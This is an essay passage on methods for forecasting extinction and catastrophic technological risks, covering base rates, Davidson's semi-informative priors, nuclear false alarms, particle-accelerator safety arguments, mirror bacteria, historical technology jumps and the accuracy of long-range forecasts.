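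If we count from 200,000 years ago, the chance of surviving the 74 years between 2026 and 2100 is 200,001/200,075, so the chance of extinction is about 0.04%. If we count from 1945, the chance of surviving them is 82/156, so the chance of extinction is about 47%.

Neither estimate is sound. The 0.04% comes from counting every year of the Stone Age as a year in which people could have destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons and didn't. The calculation behind the 47% leaves those years out, but it starts from a prior that nobody holds, with a 1/2 chance of extinction in the first year and a 10/11 chance within ten years. Eighty-one years of survival lower the estimate a great deal, but it remains unreasonably high.

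It makes more sense to estimate each new danger separately, with its own starting date and its own prior.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to make these choices more disciplined in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. The paper is about when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), not whether humans will go extinct, but the difficulty is similar because there are no past cases to count.

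A forecaster using Davidson's method chooses a starting date, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how quickly to lower that chance after failures. The forecaster sets that speed with a number of "virtual successes", which work like the imagined past events behind Laplace's rule. With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case where N = 2.

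Davidson first applied Laplace's rule to the years since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. As of 2020, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implied that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. After comparing AGI with other technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build, Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. A value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance by 2036.

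Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking how much a run of failures should change someone's mind. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/100, then 50 years of failure lower the estimated chance for the next year to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was too large and the drop to 1/105 too small.

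The starting date can still matter. Someone could argue that the count should begin in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this cuts the forecast from 4% to 0.22%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one, because technology advanced so slowly then. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast rises to about 3%.

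A trial can also be a given amount of growth instead of a year. Davidson's central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted growth in the number of researchers, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power, because both were growing fast and the following years would therefore contain many trials.

Here is what Davidson's formula gives for extinction by 2100, with one virtual success and each year as a trial:

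| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1945 | Counting from 1955 | Counting from 200,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 47% | 51% | 0.037% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% | 6.5% | 0.037% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.035% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.074% | 0.074% | 0.025% |

If the first-year chance is low, the estimate depends almost entirely on that chance, and it hardly matters whether the nuclear age began in 1945 or 1955. If someone thought in 1945 that the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000, our survival since then should barely have changed their mind.

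Davidson says the first-trial chance is the hardest input to estimate, even for AGI. Estimating it for extinction is harder still, since no technology has ever caused extinction. The method also leaves out evidence about causes, such as how capable AI systems already are or how many warheads are ready to launch. It can rule out some careless forecasts, but it can't supply the missing prior.

### Multiplying incidents by the chance of escalation

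The historical record on nuclear war includes many false alarms and crises, as well as years without a war. Researchers can estimate how often such incidents happen and multiply that rate by the chance that one leads to war.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did this for wars between the United States and Russia that begin when one side mistakenly believes it is under attack. American officers handle a possible attack in stages. If one type of sensor picks up signs of a missile, they hold a conference to investigate. If a second type seems to confirm the attack, they hold a more serious one. If they are still confident that the attack is real, a third conference brings in the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

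Each year from 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences and either zero or two second-stage conferences. Barrett and colleagues know of no third-stage conference in the United States. The closest Russian equivalent came in 1995, when Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket.

The model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that one reaches a country's leaders and the chance that they then launch. For steps with no recorded failures, Barrett and colleagues use Laplace's prior. Applied to the Norwegian rocket alone, this prior gives an average chance of 1/3 that leaders would launch the next time, a figure that depends more on the prior than on how leaders behave. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of their method is probably most obvious here.

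The prior also has the odd effect that halving the assumed number of false alarms doesn't halve the estimated risk. Fewer false alarms means fewer past cases of officers correctly dismissing one, so the model assigns a higher risk to each remaining alarm.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, covers all routes to a major nuclear war and estimates the risk only to the nearest factor of ten. The estimates are:

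| Source | Kind of war | Chance per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, main model | US–Russian war by mistake | Mean 2%, median 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, if leaders would launch only in a crisis | US–Russian war by mistake | Mean 1%, median 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | None given |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the low end of the main model's range would imply a 1.5% chance of war by 2100, and the high end would imply a 99.5% chance. Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years that the warning systems had been running, but those years could rule out only risks above about 8% a year.

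The data are also old, because the American military stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, including the chance of a crisis, which they base mostly on the Cold War. But they also leave out many ways a war could start.

These are also estimates of the chance of war, not of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. They cite one model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun, and another that predicts less smoke and milder effects. If a nuclear war has an even chance of happening by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.07% for extinction from nuclear war implies that such a war would have about a 1 in 700 chance of killing everyone.

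### Do near misses show fragility or working safeguards?

Hellman argues that near misses contain information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. If a coin lands on tails 66 times in a row, we learn something about how it is weighted, and we learn more if it sometimes wobbles on its edge before falling.

The supersonic airliner Concorde, for example, had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre hit debris on the runway, burst and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. This full sequence was new, but its early steps had happened before. Concorde tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before the crash.

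It is much harder to say how close a political crisis came to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. By one account, a captain ordered his crew to arm a torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests 25% as a reasonable estimate of the chance of launch, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) mentions another account, in which the submarine never came close to launching.

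Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war and set out 14 ways such a war could begin. They gave no overall probability because they thought it would require too much guesswork. Specialists disagree even about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues, who argue that many came quite close, and Tertrais, who argues that none since the Second World War did.

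The number of near misses barely changes the estimated yearly risk of war. Suppose there were 60 incidents in 73 years and none led to war. The rate is 0.82 a year, and by Laplace's rule the next incident has a 1/62 chance of leading to war, so the yearly risk is about 1.3%. With only ten incidents, the same calculation gives 1.1%, and with a thousand it gives 1.4%. More incidents mean more opportunities for war, but also more occasions on which people avoided it, and the two effects almost cancel. Counting the 73 years without a war, and ignoring the incidents, also gives 1.3%. Near misses therefore add information only if we can judge how close each one came to war.

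The count does limit how close the incidents came to war on average. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been 0.95^60, or about 5%. Most were probably less dangerous than that, but a few could have been far more dangerous, as President Kennedy thought the Cuban crisis was.

The best evidence that the safeguards worked is the large number of alarms that officers dismissed at the first stage. In normal times they needed confirmation from a second type of sensor, which protects well against a faulty chip or a strange reflection. But that evidence comes mostly from calm periods. According to an account that Barrett and colleagues quote, American officers gave intelligence about rising tensions as much weight as satellites or radar, and any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, one faulty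 sensor could therefore have been enough to justify that confidence.

Barrett and colleagues assume that crises will take up less than 0.2% of the time but attribute about half of the risk to them. If they are right, hundreds of alarms dismissed in quiet years are weak evidence about how officers would respond to one in a crisis.

Vice quotes Baum as writing that the absence of nuclear war shows "that we have been lucky", not that deterrence works. But the absence of war can't show that we have been lucky either, since it would be likely if deterrence worked well and quite possible if it worked badly.

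### Cosmic rays and particle accelerators

Some new dangers have an old natural counterpart, which gives forecasters a record far longer than the history of the technology. For instance, long before anyone built a particle accelerator, cosmic rays were producing collisions more violent than those in accelerators.

The comparison works only if the natural collisions match the artificial ones in the ways that affect the risk. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on in an accelerator can create something almost at rest, which would have far more time to interact with the Earth.

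Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven were concerned about strangelets, small lumps of hypothetical strange matter. One team considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, which could produce slow strangelets. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow these further, and stars would absorb them while forming. Dangerous strangelets would then make the stars explode, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often such strangelets can form. The team put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

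The worry about the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, was that it might create tiny black holes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists argued that these would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

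### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues praise the layered approach, but warn against taking very small risk estimates at face value. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

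Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The strangelet argument needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment is wrong.

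Experts can also make serious mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues also consider the Brookhaven report flawed because it didn't allow for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this only after the collider had run for five years. If Thomas is right that no such correction is needed, the mistake was in their correction. Either way, a careful argument about the destruction of the Earth contained an error, though it made little practical difference because the corrected risk was still tiny.

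A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which weakens the warning somewhat. The important number is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this number should be. It is a prior for a danger with no record, so their method has the same difficulty as Davidson's.

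They answer some other objections better. Extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. More arguments can also provide reassurance, even though each might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. However, the arguments must fail for different reasons, and two that rely on the same theory of physics might fail together.

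A sceptic could also apply the warning to Ord and colleagues, since they might be wrong too. They reply that even someone 90% sure that the report's figure is right should put the probability at about one in ten million (0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million), which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Mirror bacteria

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research on creating mirror bacteria. The biologists thought the bacteria would probably escape both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might then spread widely and cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale.

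The argument depends on how living things recognise each other's molecules. Many immune defences work by binding to molecules of a particular shape, and a mirror-image molecule might fit as badly as a left hand in a right-hand glove. Viruses that infect bacteria would similarly struggle to infect mirror-image cells.

If nobody has built a mirror bacterium, there have been no trials, and Davidson's formula returns the first-trial chance that the forecaster put in. Cosmic rays are reassuring about particle colliders because they produce the same kind of collisions, but the absence of mirror bacteria in nature isn't evidence that they would be harmless. Ordinary bacteria evolve by small changes, and reversing a few molecules at a time would probably kill the cell long before it became a complete mirror image.

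A forecaster can still estimate the probability of each step that would lead to a catastrophe. Someone would have to make a living mirror cell, it would have to escape or be released, and it would have to find food it could use, avoid the body's defences and spread faster than people could contain it. The forecaster shouldn't treat all these steps as independent, because the feature that hides the cell from immune systems would also protect it from predators. If one of these defences fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

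ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give no probability for mirror bacteria and say that robust estimates aren't possible for biological threats of this kind. For engineered pathogens in general, they cite views that range from an "extremely low" chance of extinction to 1 in 30 over the next century.

The biologists' argument may be flawed too, but this matters less for a warning than for a reassurance. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that they are right about the mechanism. If they are right, releasing the bacteria has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and if they are wrong, it is harmless. Releasing them would still carry a 2% risk. Showing that the risk was one in a billion would require near certainty about every step. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty without making a living mirror cell, for example by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror-image molecules.

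## Have forecasts of continuity missed sudden technological dangers?

Technology occasionally jumps far ahead of its earlier trend, and some of those jumps have been dangerous. Forecasters who expect the trend to continue will miss them, but expecting jumps leads to many false alarms, so it matters how common the dangerous ones are.

### How common are jumps?

The research group AI Impacts searched history for sudden jumps in technology, partly to judge whether AI might advance in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls these jumps discontinuities and measures them in years of progress at the earlier pace. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was growing by 2 units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800 today, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old pace. Only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

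The researchers examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress. In many cases, though, the earlier data were too patchy to predict confidently what should have come next. Excluding those cases, 12 of the 38 trends had a jump of at least a century's progress, and just ten events produced all of these jumps.

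That is 32% of the trends, but the share for technology in general is probably much lower. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. Its figures are at best a loose upper bound because it was looking for jumps.

Even in this sample, the trends averaged only about one clear jump of at least a century's progress per 1,000 years. At that rate, a given trend has roughly a 10% chance of such a jump within a century, so a forecaster who predicts continuity for one technology will usually be right. But if 50 technologies could each become dangerous through a jump, we should expect about five jumps among them in a century.

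The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the growth of British warships.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten sudden jumps in technology, most of which weren't dangerous. They include an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge in New York and a new superconductor. Three were weapons: a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

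People could also have predicted some of the jumps. An unpowered missile can coast across the Atlantic only if it starts out at thousands of miles an hour. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have worked out that the speed record for crossing the ocean would jump once a rocket had the range.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of an equal weight of TNT to roughly twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

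In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine". The Otago Daily Times reported in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved such hopes false. But Rutherford's claim, as quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), covered only the methods and knowledge that physicists had at the time.

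Rutherford had good grounds for doubting that splitting atoms could be a source of power. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy). But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. Even with protons of just 20,000 electronvolts, physicists would have put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

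Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on, so nobody would have to fire a new particle at every atom. After about 80 doublings, the descendants of a single neutron could split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard had no evidence that any element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His early candidates, beryllium and indium, were wrong. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, asking it to withdraw the secret patent on chain reactions that he had assigned to it. A month later, after learning that uranium atoms could split, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

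Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote usable atomic energy seemed. Then, in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium was splitting into large pieces, although physicists had believed that a nucleus could lose only small ones. Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that the result was impossible. He changed his mind when he saw the evidence a few hours later, and he was soon talking about bombs.

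Most experts still doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. Bohr argued in April 1939 that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would take an entire country's efforts. The British government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, didn't think a bomb was possible at all. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, and governments began to take the idea more seriously.

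Some doubts about the atomic bomb lasted until 1945. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer on active duty during the war, blamed his disbelief on "long experience with explosives in the Navy", according to a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise.

Leahy's mistake is the clearest case of a misleading base rate, since no explosive in his experience had worked by splitting atoms. Rutherford's 1933 forecast failed instead because it left out fission, which nobody had discovered yet, though he was right about every process physicists knew of. The doubts of 1939 came mostly from a bad estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need.

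Rutherford had also used a base-rate argument some years earlier. He told a friend not to worry about runaway atomic reactions, because if they were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch at first reasoned similarly that a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits still existed. But more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. The bomb's makers purified uranium-235, which doesn't happen in nature, so the survival of the deposits was no evidence about whether a bomb was possible. A chain reaction had also in fact occurred naturally. In 1972, French scientists discovered that one had taken place about two billion years ago in a uranium deposit in what is now Gabon.

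The physicists don't seem to have had much normalcy bias, because many of them changed their minds within weeks of seeing new evidence. Not all experts had expected continuity, either. The chemist Frederick Soddy had warned about the energy in atoms since 1903, and the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably learn to release it, though perhaps not for a century.

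### The ozone hole

Scientists expected damage to the ozone layer but were wrong about where it would appear and how fast. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA. In the 1970s, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, as a growing source of the chlorine that destroys ozone.

The early forecasts in this table come from Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the rest from Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*:

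| Source | Loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| American forecast, 1976 | 7.5% eventually, worldwide |
| Follow-up by the same research council | 16.5% eventually, half of it within 30 years |
| American forecast, 1982 | 5% to 9% in 100 years, worldwide |
| Measurements reported in 1985 | About 30% over Antarctica in October |

Although the Antarctic figure isn't directly comparable with the worldwide forecasts, nobody had predicted such a large loss in that place or season. Scientists had expected the first clear signs at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, but the worst losses were between 16 and 20.

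Forecasters missed the Antarctic ozone loss mainly because their models were faulty. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, pointed out that people often accepted results from simple models of the air at 30° north as estimates for the whole world. These models left out a process that matters most near the South Pole. Most chlorine in the upper atmosphere sits in compounds that don't attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form below −80°C, and reactions on their particles turn those compounds into chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms that destroy 1% to 2% of the ozone a day. Explorers had reported such clouds around 1900, but nobody had understood their importance.

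In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) reject the popular story that NASA threw away satellite readings because they looked too low. Bhartia was on the NASA team that presented the first satellite map of the hole, so he has a stake in the matter, but the account is detailed. The software flagged readings far below 200 units because its reference profiles, built from earlier measurements, ran from 200 to 650. When the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, they noticed the problem within hours. They checked the readings against a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had mistakenly reported normal values about twice as high. Correct data arrived that October and confirmed the hole, but Farman and colleagues published first.

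Past frequencies contributed slightly to the delay because they determined which readings the software flagged as suspicious. The team might have questioned the ground station's readings sooner if it had expected change more strongly, but checking a strange reading against a second instrument is normally good practice.

The broader warning about CFCs was correct, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer* describes a simulation in which, without such agreements, nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone disappears by 2065.

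### Feared dangers that didn't arrive

**Setting fire to the atmosphere.** During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough heat to fuse the surrounding air too, the reaction could spread around the world. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the bomb project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

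Bethe estimated that the bomb wouldn't produce enough heat or pressure to ignite the atmosphere. But according to an article in Physics Today, the physicists couldn't rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. The atmosphere didn't ignite when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the following year. A fire of this kind can spread only if the air gains heat from fusion faster than it loses heat as radiation. They made generous assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as 1.6 at some temperatures, but the bombs then planned could not come close to producing those temperatures. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

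The fear was mistaken, and no precaution caused the safe outcome. The physicists' calculations changed only how confident they could be. A base rate would have helped them little, because nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb.

**Engineered bacteria.** In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The next year, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most work could resume with safeguards, including the use of bacteria too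 weak to survive outside a laboratory.

No epidemic followed. That alone doesn't show the fear was mistaken, because good safeguards could have prevented an epidemic even if the experiments were dangerous. It is more informative that there was still no epidemic after the American government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s and companies were soon growing engineered *E. coli* in large tanks to make insulin. Researchers also tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

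The original fear therefore seems to have been largely mistaken, at least for ordinary laboratory strains. The direct tests matter because the record is short. By the rule of three, 50 years without an outbreak is strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about 6%. Counting separate experiments instead of years would give a much smaller upper limit, but most of those experiments were of kinds that had worried few people. The lack of outbreaks is also weak evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe, since they might escape defences that work against *E. coli*.

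In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people, about a hundredth of the number he predicted.

The past frequency of famines gave some reason to worry. A famine in China had killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, although the outside world didn't yet know how many. But Ehrlich's figure was several times larger than the toll of any known famine, and depended on harvests failing to keep up with population. Instead, farmers planted new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

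In this case people's efforts did prevent some deaths. Plant breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before the book appeared. But their success doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast, because he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

Ehrlich made much the same error as the physicists who doubted atomic energy. He relied on existing methods and trends and failed to foresee a sudden change, though this one made the world safer.

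### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

Systematic studies find that most predictions of new technology fail. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Specialists in a technology were no more accurate about it than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology, which forecasts of catastrophe depend on, were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

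The same study found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that things would stay the same and predictions of change, so it does not clearly support the habit of expecting continuity.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge these forecasts, and the panel rated fewer than half as good and timely. Forecasts about computing and communications did better, with a success rate of about 80%. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament similarly underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

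Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since something "very likely" should happen more than half the time. But this hit rate doesn't measure how often important technologies arrive unexpectedly. The panel judged only the innovations on the list, so a dangerous invention that Kahn and Wiener never thought of couldn't lower their score.

Older forecasts are also hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many were too vague to judge and that few came with probabilities. A forecaster who called a danger unlikely may have meant 20% or one in a million.

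### Why stories can't settle the argument

Muehlhauser also noticed that defenders of long-range forecasting tend to list a few predictions that look prescient, while critics list a few that failed badly. People arguing about technological danger choose examples in the same way, with one side citing Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power and the other citing Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine.

Neither list is a fair sample, for the same reason that stories of ignored disaster warnings aren't. Historians look for people who doubted the atomic bomb, but not for experts who correctly dismissed weapons that never worked. People also forget most false alarms, and they remember Ehrlich's partly because his book was popular.

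Suppose a historian finds four dangers that experts had wrongly dismissed. Those four cases alone don't show how often the experts were wrong. The error rate would be 50% if they had dismissed eight dangers in total, but less than 0.5% if they had dismissed 900.

A fair test has to count all four combinations of forecast and outcome. Here is an invented example with 1,000 possible dangers:

| | Danger arrived | Danger didn't arrive | Total |
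|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warned of it | 6 correct warnings | 94 false alarms | 100 |
| Experts expected continuity | 4 misses | 896 correct reassurances | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

These experts' forecasts were informative, even though 94% of their warnings were false and they missed 40% of the real dangers. A danger they warned about had a 6% chance of occurring, compared with 0.4% for one they dismissed.

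Someone who always predicted continuity would have been right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the experts, but would have missed all ten real dangers. If people can prevent a danger once warned, the experts' six correct warnings outweigh their 94 false alarms whenever a miss does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm.

To fill in such a table, researchers would need to list possible dangers before knowing which ones arrived, and record dated forecasts with probabilities. The cases in this section show that this is hard to do afterwards, because the result for a danger can depend on whose forecast is counted. Rutherford's forecast was a miss, but Soddy had correctly warned of the same danger. People often call the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere a false alarm, but Bethe correctly concluded, after considering it, that this would not happen.

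Prevented disasters are especially hard to classify because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. One solution is to make the forecast conditional. For example, scientists could predict how much ozone would disappear if CFC use grew by 3% a year. Governments restricted CFCs, so nobody can observe the outcome, but Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation of that case in which severe ozone losses cover the whole globe by 2060.

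If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record that forecasters had missed it. Every extinction forecast that people live to score must therefore be a false alarm or a correct reassurance. Our survival favours forecasters who gave low probabilities, but usually only slightly, so researchers can test forecasters properly only on smaller dangers.

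## How can base rates be combined with arguments about causes?

A forecaster can adjust a base rate for causal evidence, average the rates from several reference classes, or split a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Each method combines history and theory into a single number, and that number depends heavily on judgments that nobody can check against data.

### Updating a base rate

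Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the catastrophe is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if it isn't. A prior of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%.

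The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate when the evidence is an argument, because the forecaster has to judge how often people have made equally convincing arguments about dangers that weren't real. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 possible dangers, a warning was about 6.3 times as likely for a real danger as for an imaginary one, which raises a 1% prior to 6%. Nobody has a record like this for arguments about extinction, so their likelihood ratio is a guess.

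Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a probability of 0.1% to 11%. If all three depend on the same assumption about how AI systems will behave, they may be worth little more than one argument, and the resulting probability would be closer to 0.5%. The base rate may also include some of the evidence already. Someone who starts from the fate of animals that met a more capable species has already assumed that AI will surpass us, so they shouldn't then raise the estimate because AI is improving quickly.

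### Averaging several reference classes

*Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting for anything they leave out. For example, a visitor to San Francisco might choose a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food. But if the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, these won't help much in predicting how the meal will taste.

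The method of averaging can matter as much as the choice of classes. Suppose three classes imply a 0.04%, 2% and 15% chance of extinction in a century, and a forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers are invented. The arithmetic mean is

0.5 × 0.04% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.62%.

For the geometric mean, the forecaster raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

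0.0004^0.5 × 0.02^0.3 × 0.15^0.2 ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%.

A safety rule that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 1% would pass on the first average and fail on the second. The two averages also respond very differently to changes in the inputs:

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.42% |
| Lowest rate is 100 times lower | 3.6% | 0.042% |
| Highest rate doubles to 30% | 6.6% | 0.49% |
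| 0.1 of the weight moves from the highest class to the lowest | 2.1% | 0.23% |

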